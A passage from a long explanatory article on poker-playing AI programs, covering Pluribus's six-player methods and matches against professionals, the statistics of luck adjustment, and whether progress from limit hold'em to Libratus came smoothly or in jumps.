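ReBeL played 7,500 hands, scored with AIVAT, against Dong Kim, the human who had done best against Libratus. ReBeL's win was statistically significant, but its margin was not significantly larger than Libratus's. Libratus did clearly better than ReBeL against Baby Tartanian8. The programs therefore have no single ranking, and ReBeL's win over one specialist is weaker evidence than Libratus's win over four.

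ReBeL needed less than two seconds per hand on average, though generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. It could also adapt to any stack size within seconds. The researchers did not release the poker code, partly because this flexibility would make it useful for cheating.

### Student of Games and later programs

By 2021, solving during play was no longer specific to poker. *Student of Games* (2021, final version 2023) describes a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. The algorithm combines search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning, and provably approaches perfect play as computing power and the accuracy of its networks increase. In heads-up no-limit, it beat the strongest openly available program.

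The largest published win over Slumbot among these programs is still GTO Wizard AI's 194 ± 41 mbb/g in 2022. Provost and colleagues attribute part of its strength to calculating strategies during play, but the match doesn't show how much this contributed.

Recent programs have also reached Slumbot's level without search. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a program that won 33 ± 19 mbb/g over a million hands against Slumbot's 2022 version, after 63 hours of training on four consumer graphics cards. The network by Kubíček and colleagues, trained for four days, scored 28.2 mbb/g more than Slumbot would have scored against itself with the same cards. Before 2017, a program of this strength needed a huge stored strategy. The programs with the largest margins over the old competition winners still use search.

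Other work makes the search faster. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* divides each iteration of CFR among the cores of one desktop machine. After the flop, this was 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than a single core. An iteration took about 50 milliseconds on a game tree with more than a billion possible histories, so a program could complete about a hundred in five seconds. DeepStack ran 1,000 iterations for most decisions, but on trees with only about 10^7 decision points.

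All of these programs aim for an equilibrium, so they win less from weak players than they could. *AlphaExploitem* tries to win more with a neural network that reads the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In tests on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, it took advantage of weak opponents, including some unlike those it had trained against. Li and Huang's program instead uses statistics, departing from equilibrium only once an opponent's habits differ from it by more than chance would explain. Against 24 artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em, it gained 6.2 times as much as a program that waited for proof that exploitation was profitable.

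Li and Huang's program stayed within its limit on exploitability in all 36,000 hands they checked. A simpler method, which used the same statistics to mix equilibrium play with a best response, exceeded the limit 13.6-fold. But the program checks each new strategy by computing an exact best response, which is far from feasible in no-limit hold'em.

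## Pluribus and the six-player game

DeepStack, Libratus and their successors aimed for an equilibrium because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Most people play poker at larger tables, where that guarantee doesn't hold. In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The program played six-player no-limit hold'em using much the same methods, but without the guarantee.

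### What changes with a third player

In the three-player game of heads and tails described earlier, a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose. One reason is that when players choose their equilibrium strategies separately, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else.

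Suppose the ring is a clock face and there are three players. They are in equilibrium when they stand four hours apart, which they can do in infinitely many ways, such as 12, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; or 2, 6 and 10. If each player works out a different equilibrium, they might choose 12, 5 and 10. The player at 12 is then only two hours from the player at 10 and would do better at half past one, three and a half hours from both neighbors. Their combined choices are therefore not an equilibrium, even though each player followed one. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

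Equilibria are also harder to find in zero-sum games with more than two players. No known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Any such game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when we add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the other two players' total, so finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is at least as hard.

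With more than two players, CFR is not proven to converge, though it still keeps each player's regret low. It also provably learns to avoid any action that does worse than some other strategy no matter what the opponents do. Neither guarantee covers play against people, who took no part in the self-play.

Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, rather than for an equilibrium. The evidence for Pluribus's strength therefore comes from its matches.

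### The blueprint

Like Libratus, Pluribus started from a blueprint. The researchers computed it through self-play with Monte Carlo CFR, using no hands played by people. For the first 400 minutes they used linear CFR, scaling down all the accumulated totals every ten minutes, so that by the end of this period the first ten minutes counted a fortieth as much as the last ten.

The blueprint was very coarse. It distinguished every hand before the flop but used only 200 buckets in each later round, whereas Libratus used 2.5 million on the turn. It allowed between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation. The researchers chose these sizes manually, after seeing which ones earlier versions of Pluribus had used.

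After 200 minutes, the algorithm also began to skip actions with very negative regret in 95% of iterations. This saved time and made the buckets more useful. An average bucket on the flop covers 6,434 combinations of private and public cards, and all of them share one strategy. Good players fold most hands early at a six-player table, so many of those combinations almost never come up in strong play. Because the algorithm visits them less often, the bucket's strategy can fit the combinations that are actually played.

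### Looking ahead with four continuations

Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint before the flop and always computed a new strategy after it. Libratus had solved to the end of the hand, but the remaining game grows exponentially with the number of players. If more than two players saw the flop, Pluribus looked ahead only to the start of the turn or to the second raise, whichever came first. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this limit reduced the computing and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

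If Pluribus had assumed that everyone would follow the blueprint after that point, opponents could have exploited it. For example, if the blueprint folded too many hands on the turn, Pluribus would overvalue reaching the turn with a weak hand and bet too many weak hands on the flop. Opponents could then profit by calling more often on the turn.

Pluribus instead let each remaining player choose among the kinds of continuation that Modicum had used at the end of the flop: the blueprint and three versions of it that favored folding, calling or raising. Pluribus made each of the three by multiplying the blueprint's probability of the favored action by five and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. If the blueprint folds 25% of the time, calls 50% and raises 25%, the version that favors folding folds 62.5% of the time, calls 25% and raises 12.5%. Players chose without seeing each other's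 choices, and they could mix the four. A plan that worked only if opponents kept folding therefore did badly, because an opponent could switch to calling.

Modicum had let only the opponent choose a continuation, which gave the opponent extra power and made the program play too cautiously. Pluribus could therefore choose a continuation for itself as well.

Like DeepStack, Pluribus tracked its own range, and it also tracked a range for each opponent. In each search, it worked out how to play every hand it could have before playing the one it had, which kept its bets from revealing its cards.

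Pluribus had no access to its opponents' strategies, so it calculated their ranges by assuming they had used its own strategy. Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk of this method, called unsafe solving, because it tends to win more in practice and ran about four times faster. To reduce the risk, they restarted each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents who had played differently earlier in the round.

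### Cost

The blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm put the price at about $144 at the cheapest cloud rates. By their earlier figures, the Libratus blueprint had taken about 6 million core-hours, nearly 500 times as many. The paper also compares the hardware that programs used during play:

| Program | Game | Hardware during play |
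|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | 480 custom chips |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit | 100 CPUs |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit | 2 CPUs |

Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals play. The $144 covers only the final training run, not the earlier versions, the experiments or the researchers' time. Even so, the figure shows that computing power was no longer the obstacle. The researchers suspected that linear CFR made training about three times faster and that their method of skipping actions doubled the speed again, but they did not measure either effect with six players.

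### Five professionals and one Pluribus

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and every player started each hand with 10,000 chips (100 big blinds). The 13 professionals who took part had each won at least $1 million at poker. They included Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of the game, and four who had faced Libratus: Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay. They played online under aliases and knew which player was Pluribus, but not who the other people were.

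Participation was uneven. Five of the 13 filled about 70% of the human seats, and one played only 488 hands.

The players shared $50,000. Each received this amount per hand:

$1 + $0.005 × (the player's luck-adjusted winnings in mbb/g)

There were limits on the winnings that counted, which kept the payment between $0.40 and $1.60. Within those limits, each big blind was worth $5 to a player, so the incentive was similar to that of a small-stakes game. The pool was fixed, so the players together earned the same total no matter how much they lost to Pluribus.

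After adjusting for luck with a version of AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus won 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25. The supplement gives 47.7 and 25.0.

The participants also played 13 more hands than planned. The researchers excluded these, although including them would have raised the average to 50.9 mbb/g. Facebook (2019), where Brown worked, announced the result with a p-value of 0.021, while the p-value in the paper is 0.028. An average of 50.9 with the same standard error would give 0.021, so the announcement may have included the extra hands.

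### One professional and five copies

In the other experiment, one person played at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, both winners of major tournaments, each played 5,000 hands from home. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. To reduce luck further, the researchers replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the person's seat and subtracted that copy's score from the person's.

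Pluribus beat the two by an average of 32 mbb/g according to the paper, or 32.7 according to the supplement. Loeliger played his 5,000 hands too late for the paper, and Facebook published his result separately. The table gives all results in mbb/g, with two-sided 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Opponents | Hands | Lead of Pluribus | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
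| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | −1 to 97 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | −3 to 83 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | −14 to 65 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 3 to 62 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | −15 to 25 |
| All three together | 15,000 | 23 | about 10 | 3 to 44 |

The first row shows Pluribus's average winnings and the others show the person's losses, so the figures are not directly comparable. The five copies of Pluribus learned their strategy in the same self-play, so their choices fit together in a way that separately chosen strategies might not. Playing against five people is therefore a better test of whether Pluribus can cope with opponents who play differently.

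### A loss in chips

Before adjustment for luck, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/g in the main experiment, with a standard error of 88, according to Kim and Sandholm. That is about 70,000 chips over the 10,000 hands. The adjustment raised the result by 118 mbb/g, turning the loss into a win.

AIVAT gives an unbiased estimate of a player's average winnings, and a player cannot raise the expected score by playing to suit the method. *Playing the Player* (2025), a paper on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, wrongly objects that AIVAT does not measure profit, describing it as a score for how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself.

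A correction of this size is also plausible. If luck is unrelated to the adjusted score, the two standard errors imply that luck would typically move the result by about 84 mbb/g. A shift of at least 118 mbb/g in either direction would then happen about one time in six. Counting only chips, the researchers would have needed roughly 130,000 hands for a lead of 48 mbb/g to be statistically significant.

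The supplement also lists each participant's score after subtracting only the estimated value of the private cards everyone was dealt. Weighted by hands played, these scores put the humans about 73 mbb/g ahead of Pluribus, nearly the same margin as in the chip count. Bad starting cards therefore do not explain the loss. The rest of the adjustment must come from the public cards, Pluribus's own random choices and the averaging over other hands it could have held.

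Outsiders cannot reproduce the AIVAT analysis because it requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions, and the published hands include only the actions. Kim and Sandholm faced the same limit in their own tests on these hands. They write that the 2019 results were correct, but Sandholm also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

### Whether Pluribus was superhuman

Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that Pluribus had "achieved superhuman performance at multiplayer poker". Facebook explained that "superhuman" means a program beats people, including elite professionals, in the long run.

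The statistical evidence for Pluribus is weaker than that for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test of the main experiment would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper's two experiments are more convincing together, because results this favorable would occur about once in 500 attempts if Pluribus had no advantage in either.

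That makes it likely that Pluribus was better than these professionals on average, but does not show that it was better than the best of them. Loeliger's result is compatible with a small advantage for either side. The main experiment cannot rank the 14 players, because AIVAT needs a player's full strategy and nobody knows the humans' strategies. The participant who played the most hands won 142 mbb/g with a standard error of 86, which could mean great skill or good luck.

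The professionals also had limited time to find weaknesses. Sessions usually lasted four hours, and the opponents changed. In an online forum discussion collected in gwern's *Pluribus*, Brown replied to this concern by pointing out that the program's results had not declined over the 12 days. He also said that the players had found no weaknesses and did not expect to find any with more time. Daily results are noisy, so the lack of a decline is only weak evidence. In the same thread, someone who had talked with a participant reported that the participant thought the program "definitely had holes". That account is second-hand, and the player did not show that he could profit from any holes.

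Elias had found holes in an earlier version, which he thought bluffed too often. According to a news report that gwern quotes, the researchers modified and retrained Pluribus after suggestions from him and other players. Elias said of the later version, "you couldn't find any holes". It is unclear from the report which version played the 5,000 hands in the paper. Although Pluribus trained on no human hands, people's advice helped shape it, which qualifies the statement that it learned without human data.

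Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode and the hands from the main experiment, but not the program. They wrote that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. Brown added that six-player no-limit is still popular with professionals, unlike heads-up limit. The two also have a stake in companies that hold exclusive rights to most of the underlying code. Without the program, outside researchers cannot search for a strategy that beats it. Pluribus therefore has no equivalent of the local best response test that DeepStack passed. Exploitability, as defined for two-player games, would not be a clear measure at a six-player table anyway.

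The rules of the experiment limit the claim further:

- Stacks returned to 100 big blinds after every hand. Brown and Sandholm chose this so that each hand would be a separate sample, and 100 big blinds is a standard starting amount. But the results do not cover deeper stacks or tournaments, where stacks vary. *Rational AI* (2021), a study of how the players reacted to wins and losses, also notes that they did not receive their winnings directly.
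- The researchers told the participants not to collude. Pluribus did not adapt to opponents or know who they were, so its copies could not deliberately cooperate either. Two people who secretly worked together might do much better against it, and nobody tested this. Facebook acknowledged that the approach might fail in games that leave more room for communication and collusion.

Les called Pluribus "an absolute monster bluffer", and its play gave professionals some new ideas. Its play supported the usual advice against limping, except from the small blind, where the player already has half the bet in the pot. But it often called in one round and then opened the betting in the next, which many players consider a mistake. It also used more bet sizes than people do.

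### Multi-player poker since 2019

After this result, Brown planned to move on to problems beyond poker. "We're going to close the books on poker now," he said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

Later work has mostly studied parts of the multi-player problem. Two examples mentioned earlier are safe subgame solving for more than two players and the best-response tests of Solly at Liar's Poker. Both address gaps left by Pluribus, but neither has produced a comparable result in six-player hold'em.

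In *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, Yi and Yi (2025) compared CFR, Monte Carlo CFR and two neural methods in artificial hold'em situations with two to six players. They scored each method by how closely its choices matched a reference strategy they had written themselves. Plain CFR scored best in most situations with more than two players. The programs did not play matches, so these scores don't show which method would win the most chips.

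Common tests for larger tables are also scarce. The benchmark by Provost and colleagues covers only two-player games. The six- and ten-player language-model tests described earlier rank the entries against each other. The public dataset *arena pokerkit hands* contains six-player hands from May 2026, but one of the programs relies on Slumbot, which was designed for two players. None of these tests includes Pluribus or a table of professionals, so they cannot show whether six-player programs have improved since 2019.

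## How smooth the gains were

It is easiest to check how steady progress was in limit hold'em, because Bowling and colleagues report the same two measures for the Alberta group's programs from different years: each program's exploitability and its average loss to Cepheus, the near-perfect strategy of 2014. Exploitability fell slowly for years and then very fast, while losses to Cepheus shrank at a fairly even pace.

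### Two measures of the same programs

Most of the programs played a million pairs of duplicate hands against Cepheus. PsOpti4, a 2003 program that later formed the core of Alberta's 2006 competition entry, was so slow that it played only 20,000 pairs and its exploitability could not be calculated. All figures are in mbb/g, and the margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals, judging by their size.

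| Year | Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | PsOpti4 | – | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| 2007 | Hyperborean | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| 2007 | Polaris | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| 2008 | Hyperborean | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| 2008 | Polaris | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR strategy | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
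| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

From 2007 to 2011, exploitability fell by an average of 23% a year. It then fell by a factor of 2.9 in one year and by a factor of 38 over the next two. Other teams' programs suggest that the early pace was typical. The lowest exploitability among the competition entries that Alberta measured fell from 135 mbb/g in 2010 to 91 in 2012, or 18% a year.

Losses to Cepheus shrank by about 22% a year from 2003 to 2007 and 26% a year from 2007 to 2011. CFR-BR cut exploitability by almost two thirds but did not measurably reduce losses to Cepheus. The last row is set to zero rather than measured, because any program breaks even on average against itself.

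This curve is smooth partly because it covers a small range. The gap between the 2007 Hyperborean and Cepheus was 27 mbb/g, about half of what a professional aims to win. Only one of the gains between consecutive programs from 2007 to 2012, the one from 2009 to 2010, is larger than the margin of error, so a sudden gain of two or three mbb/g could have gone undetected. A match of 100,000 hands without duplicate play would have had a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, too wide to separate Cepheus from any of these programs except PsOpti4.

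The two measures differ because Cepheus is not designed to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. Against each of the programs from 2007 to 2011, it won between 4% and 10% of what a best response would have won. Most of the decline in exploitability came from removing weaknesses that an equilibrium strategy does not target.

### The 2009 program

Hyperborean's 2009 entry was 65% more exploitable than the 2008 entry, but it lost 3.6 mbb/g less to Cepheus. That difference is about the same size as its margin of error, though it fits Alberta's earlier experiments with strategy grafting, the method behind the 2009 entry. In those experiments, the grafted strategies beat the ones they started from.

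Grafting allows finer detail, which could help the program avoid mistakes that lose money even to an equilibrium player, such as calling with a hand it should fold. But because the pieces are solved separately, the program might bluff too often after one sequence of bets and too rarely after another. Such imbalances lose little money against Cepheus but a lot against a best response.

Nobody could see this at the time, because the paper with the exploitability calculation appeared only in 2011. In it, Johanson and colleagues reported a consistent decrease in the exploitability of Alberta's programs, but their chart for 2007 to 2010 has no point for 2009. Because the series is so short, the average fall in exploitability to 2011 depends heavily on the starting year. It is 23% a year measured from 2007 and 51% a year measured from 2009.

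### Why exploitability fell so fast after 2011

Johanson and colleagues credit the gains up to 2010 to better algorithms, better abstraction techniques and more powerful hardware. Larger abstractions helped, but exploitability fell much less than their size grew. In 2008 the main Polaris strategy came from an abstraction with 266 million information sets, compared with 115 million for Hyperborean's, but was only 12% less exploitable. The 2011 abstraction had 5.8 billion information sets, about 50 times as many as Hyperborean's in 2008, and exploitability had fallen 2.5-fold.

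The CFR-BR strategy used the 2011 abstraction unchanged, so its 2.9-fold reduction in exploitability came from the new algorithm and the computing needed to run it. This reduction was slightly greater than the one achieved by three years of larger and better abstractions.

CFR-BR was still limited by its abstraction, but Cepheus was computed on the full game, so its exploitability could keep falling as long as the algorithm ran. The team had set a target of 1 mbb/g, so the final figure of 0.986 reflects when they stopped as much as what the method could achieve.

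The size of the jump also depends on whether progress is measured as a percentage or in mbb/g. From 2007 to 2011, exploitability fell by 23% a year, or 48 mbb/g a year. If it had kept falling by 23% a year, it would have reached 1 mbb/g in about 2029, 15 years after Cepheus arrived. If it had kept falling by 48 mbb/g a year, it would have reached zero in early 2013, almost a year before Cepheus.

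Percentages better reflect how hard the game was to solve, since the last few points required a new algorithm and a much larger computation, but points are more useful for measuring what an opponent could win. The fall from 106 to 37 mbb/g removed 69 mbb/g of possible losses, while the much more celebrated fall from 37 to 0.986 removed 36.

### The size of the games solved

The largest game that researchers could solve provides another record of progress. The next table counts information sets.

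| Year | Game | Information sets | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 × 10^6 | – |
| 2007 | Simplified limit hold'em, in the first CFR paper | 5.7 × 10^7 | 3.8-fold |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold'em | 3.8 × 10^10 | 3.7-fold |
| 2014 | Full limit hold'em, without suit symmetries | 1.38 × 10^13 | 19-fold |

Growth was very steady until 2012, even though the method changed from linear programming to CFR during that period. At that pace, researchers would have reached full limit hold'em in about 2016, but they reached it roughly two and a half years earlier.

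The last step was a 363-fold increase, and its memory needs can be roughly divided among causes. Bowling and colleagues estimated that ordinary CFR would need 262 terabytes for the full game. In the same format, the 2012 game would take about 0.7 terabytes, assuming a similar number of actions per information set. Cepheus used 10.9 terabytes. On these figures:

- compression reduced the memory needed about 12-fold;
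- storing only the regrets, without an average strategy, halved it;
- the team used about 15 times as much storage as the 2012 game would have needed.

These factors multiply to give the whole increase. The factor of 15 reflects a larger budget as well as technical progress. Bowling and colleagues cite Eric Jackson's work on Slumbot for the 2012 record, and his paper's title describes the program as running on "commodity hardware". Cepheus used a cluster of 200 machines.

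Computing time is harder to divide. In Tammelin's tests, CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as CFR. If the same ratio held for the full game, ordinary CFR would have taken the cluster nearly two years instead of 68 days. But large projects usually ran CFR with sampling, and Bowling and colleagues say only that CFR+ took "considerably less computation" than the best sampling version.

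The causes also depended on each other. Johanson says in his thesis that he tuned the program to balance solution quality, memory and time. A less accurate solution would have needed less memory and time, so there is no single correct way to divide the gains among the causes.

The size of solved games is a poor guide to playing strength. At the rate that size grew from 2005 to 2012, researchers would need about another 260 years to solve no-limit hold'em, but programs beat specialists at it in 2017 without solving it.

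### From Claudico to Libratus

The most visible change in no-limit came between Carnegie Mellon's two matches against professionals. Claudico lost 92 mbb/g in 2015, and Libratus won 147 mbb/g 20 months later. The difference is 239 mbb/g, with a 95% margin of roughly 130, so the improvement was almost certainly real but its size is uncertain. Much more than the program had changed:

| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
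|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Kim, Les, Li, Polk | Chou, Kim, Les, McAulay |
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Prize fund | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing before the match | 2 to 3 million core-hours | About 15 million core-hours |
| Solving during play | On the river | From the turn, and again after each opposing bet |

Li and Polk, who had won the most from Claudico, did not play in 2017. Kim and Les played both matches. As a pair, they lost 2.5 mbb/g to Claudico and 161 mbb/g to Libratus, a change of about 158 mbb/g. The margin of error on that change is at least 170 mbb/g, so the result is consistent with both the full 239 mbb/g change and no change.

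Playing two hands at once may have made the professionals' task harder in 2017. They agreed to do so to fit more hands into the match, according to Spice (2017) in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*. The same announcement calls Libratus a "two-generation leap" from Claudico.

Communications of the ACM reported that Sandholm and his students scrapped Claudico and started again, but Brown and Sandholm's paper shows more continuity with earlier programs. Libratus grouped hands with an algorithm similar to those in Tartanian7 and Baby Tartanian8, which won the competitions of 2014 and 2016. Most of its bet sizes came from an analysis of what earlier top programs had used.

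Researchers had known about safe subgame solving for three years before Brown and Sandholm refined it, but had not used it in practice because it did much worse than unsafe solving in head-to-head matches. The refinements made it strong enough to use. A method can improve for years without affecting results, then make a large difference once it outperforms the alternative.

Matches between programs show a smaller jump than the matches against people. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest competition rivals by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/g. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/g, but Libratus's blueprint alone was no better than Baby Tartanian8. The gain from solving during play was therefore several times the usual gap between top programs, but only about a quarter of the change seen against people.

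Even this comparison probably overstates how much the best available program improved in a year. According to UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, Sandholm's team had to shrink its program to fit the competition's limit of 200 gigabytes. The competition's processing limit also ruled out sophisticated calculation during play. Part of Libratus's advantage came from not having to meet those limits.

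Tests of worst-case play show a much larger change, as they did in limit. Local best response won more than 2,500 mbb/g from leading programs of 2016 but found no weakness in DeepStack, which played its match that year. In both limit and no-limit, the newest methods removed large weaknesses that matches between programs had barely revealed.

### What forecasters expected

In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. They were wrong about limit hold'em, which was solved within 18 years, but no-limit, which is also full-scale poker, remains unsolved. To foresee the limit solution, they would have had to predict a new method as well as faster computers, because CFR was still ten years away.

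Before the Libratus match, international betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the program, according to Spice. These odds imply that it had at most a 17% to 20% chance of winning. The professionals also expected to do better. Jimmy Chou said during the match that he and his colleagues had underestimated Libratus (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*).

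The predictions that Les and Bowling made after Claudico's loss, one year and one to three years respectively, had come closer. Both knew poker programs well, Les as an opponent and Bowling as a developer, but two predictions are only weak evidence that insiders could see the change coming. The result alone also does not prove the bettors wrong, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

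For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked 37 of them when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 3.6 years, or by about the start of 2020. Libratus won its two-player match seven months after the survey, and Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table in July 2019.

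*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts Pluribus as reaching this milestone about two years early. The paper combines the same survey answers differently, which moves the 50% date to mid-2021. By the original calculation, Pluribus was only about half a year early. The survey also asked when a leading laboratory could build such a program within a year if it chose to, so the milestone was probably feasible before July 2019.

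It is debatable whether Pluribus reached the milestone. Stacks vary in World Series of Poker tournaments, while Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds. Even a strong player also needs a lot of luck to win a single large tournament, so "well enough to win" is hard to define.

The survey does not suggest that researchers generally underestimated how fast AI would progress. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers that about four of the milestones should have been reached by January 2022, but only two were. Those two, poker and a test on Atari games, came earlier than forecast. But any milestone reached so soon was likely to be ahead of its forecast, so these two are not a fair sample.

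### Jumps or thresholds

Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* called DeepStack's victory "a leap forward in the types of problems AI systems can solve". AI forecasters disagree about how often such leaps happen. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to measure them. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a metric well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure, a 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a little over five years of progress.

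The same calculation gives very different answers for limit hold'em:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Final step | Years of earlier progress in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability, in percent | −23% a year, 2007–2011 | 106 to 0.986 mbb/g, 2011–2014 | 18 |
| Exploitability, in points | −48 mbb/g a year, 2007–2011 | 106 to 0.986 mbb/g, 2011–2014 | 2.2 |
| Loss to Cepheus, in points | −4.9 mbb/g a year, 2007–2011 | 8.0 to 0 mbb/g, 2011–2014 | 1.6 |
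| Size of game solved | 3.7-fold a year, 2005–2012 | 363-fold, 2012–2014 | 4.5 |

Of the four measures, only exploitability in percent shows a large jump, with 18 years of progress in three years. The size of solved games shows a modest jump, and the other two measures moved slightly more slowly than before. AI Impacts says it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate a trend, and here that judgment largely determines the result.

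Even the largest of these figures is small by historical standards. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that each brought, at once, more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found substantial discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but the researchers mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so this proportion does not show how common they are. AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to expect large jumps in AI more often than in other technologies, but considers the question open.

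The case for steady progress is strongest where a small improvement changed the headline result. Polaris lost its match in 2007 and won in 2008, but between the two matches its exploitability fell by only 15%, its loss to Cepheus fell by only 4 mbb/g, and its luck-adjusted lead over professionals barely changed. The official result flipped because the two sides were close and the matches were short. Similarly, researchers chose 1 mbb/g as the threshold for an "essentially solved" game, and a program that improved continuously would still have crossed it on a particular day.

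DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at no-limit hold'em within about two months of each other, using similar methods that the teams say they developed independently. This also suggests that the necessary ideas and computing power had become widely available. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams built on the same published work on subgame solving.

The argument that progress came in jumps is that some gains came from new methods rather than from continuing earlier work. CFR-BR cut exploitability 2.9-fold without a larger abstraction, CFR+ and compression made the full limit game solvable, and solving during play turned a blueprint that only matched the previous champion into a program that clearly beat it. These methods took years of work, but the improvements were concentrated in a few steps.

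Steady effort can produce uneven results, and how smooth the gains in computer poker look depends partly on the measure. In limit hold'em, average results against other programs improved gradually. Worst-case play improved in large steps, and match outcomes changed suddenly when programs passed their human opponents.

There is too little data to determine how smooth the gains were. The limit series has nine exploitability figures over seven years, all from one laboratory, and the programs served different purposes. The CFR-BR strategy was a research result, while Hyperborean's 2012 competition entry still had an exploitability of 106 mbb/g, the same as in 2011. A chart of competition entries alone would show no progress between 2011 and 2012.

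Some of the acceleration may have come from being able to measure exploitability. Before the exploitability calculation appeared in 2011, developers had to judge new ideas mainly by match results. A year later, they had CFR-BR, which minimizes exploitability directly.

No-limit has no comparable series of measurements. Its programs are too large for exact exploitability calculations, the competition had no fixed opponent, and Carnegie Mellon's two matches provide only one interval. Without an earlier rate of progress, the change from Claudico to Libratus cannot be converted into years of progress.
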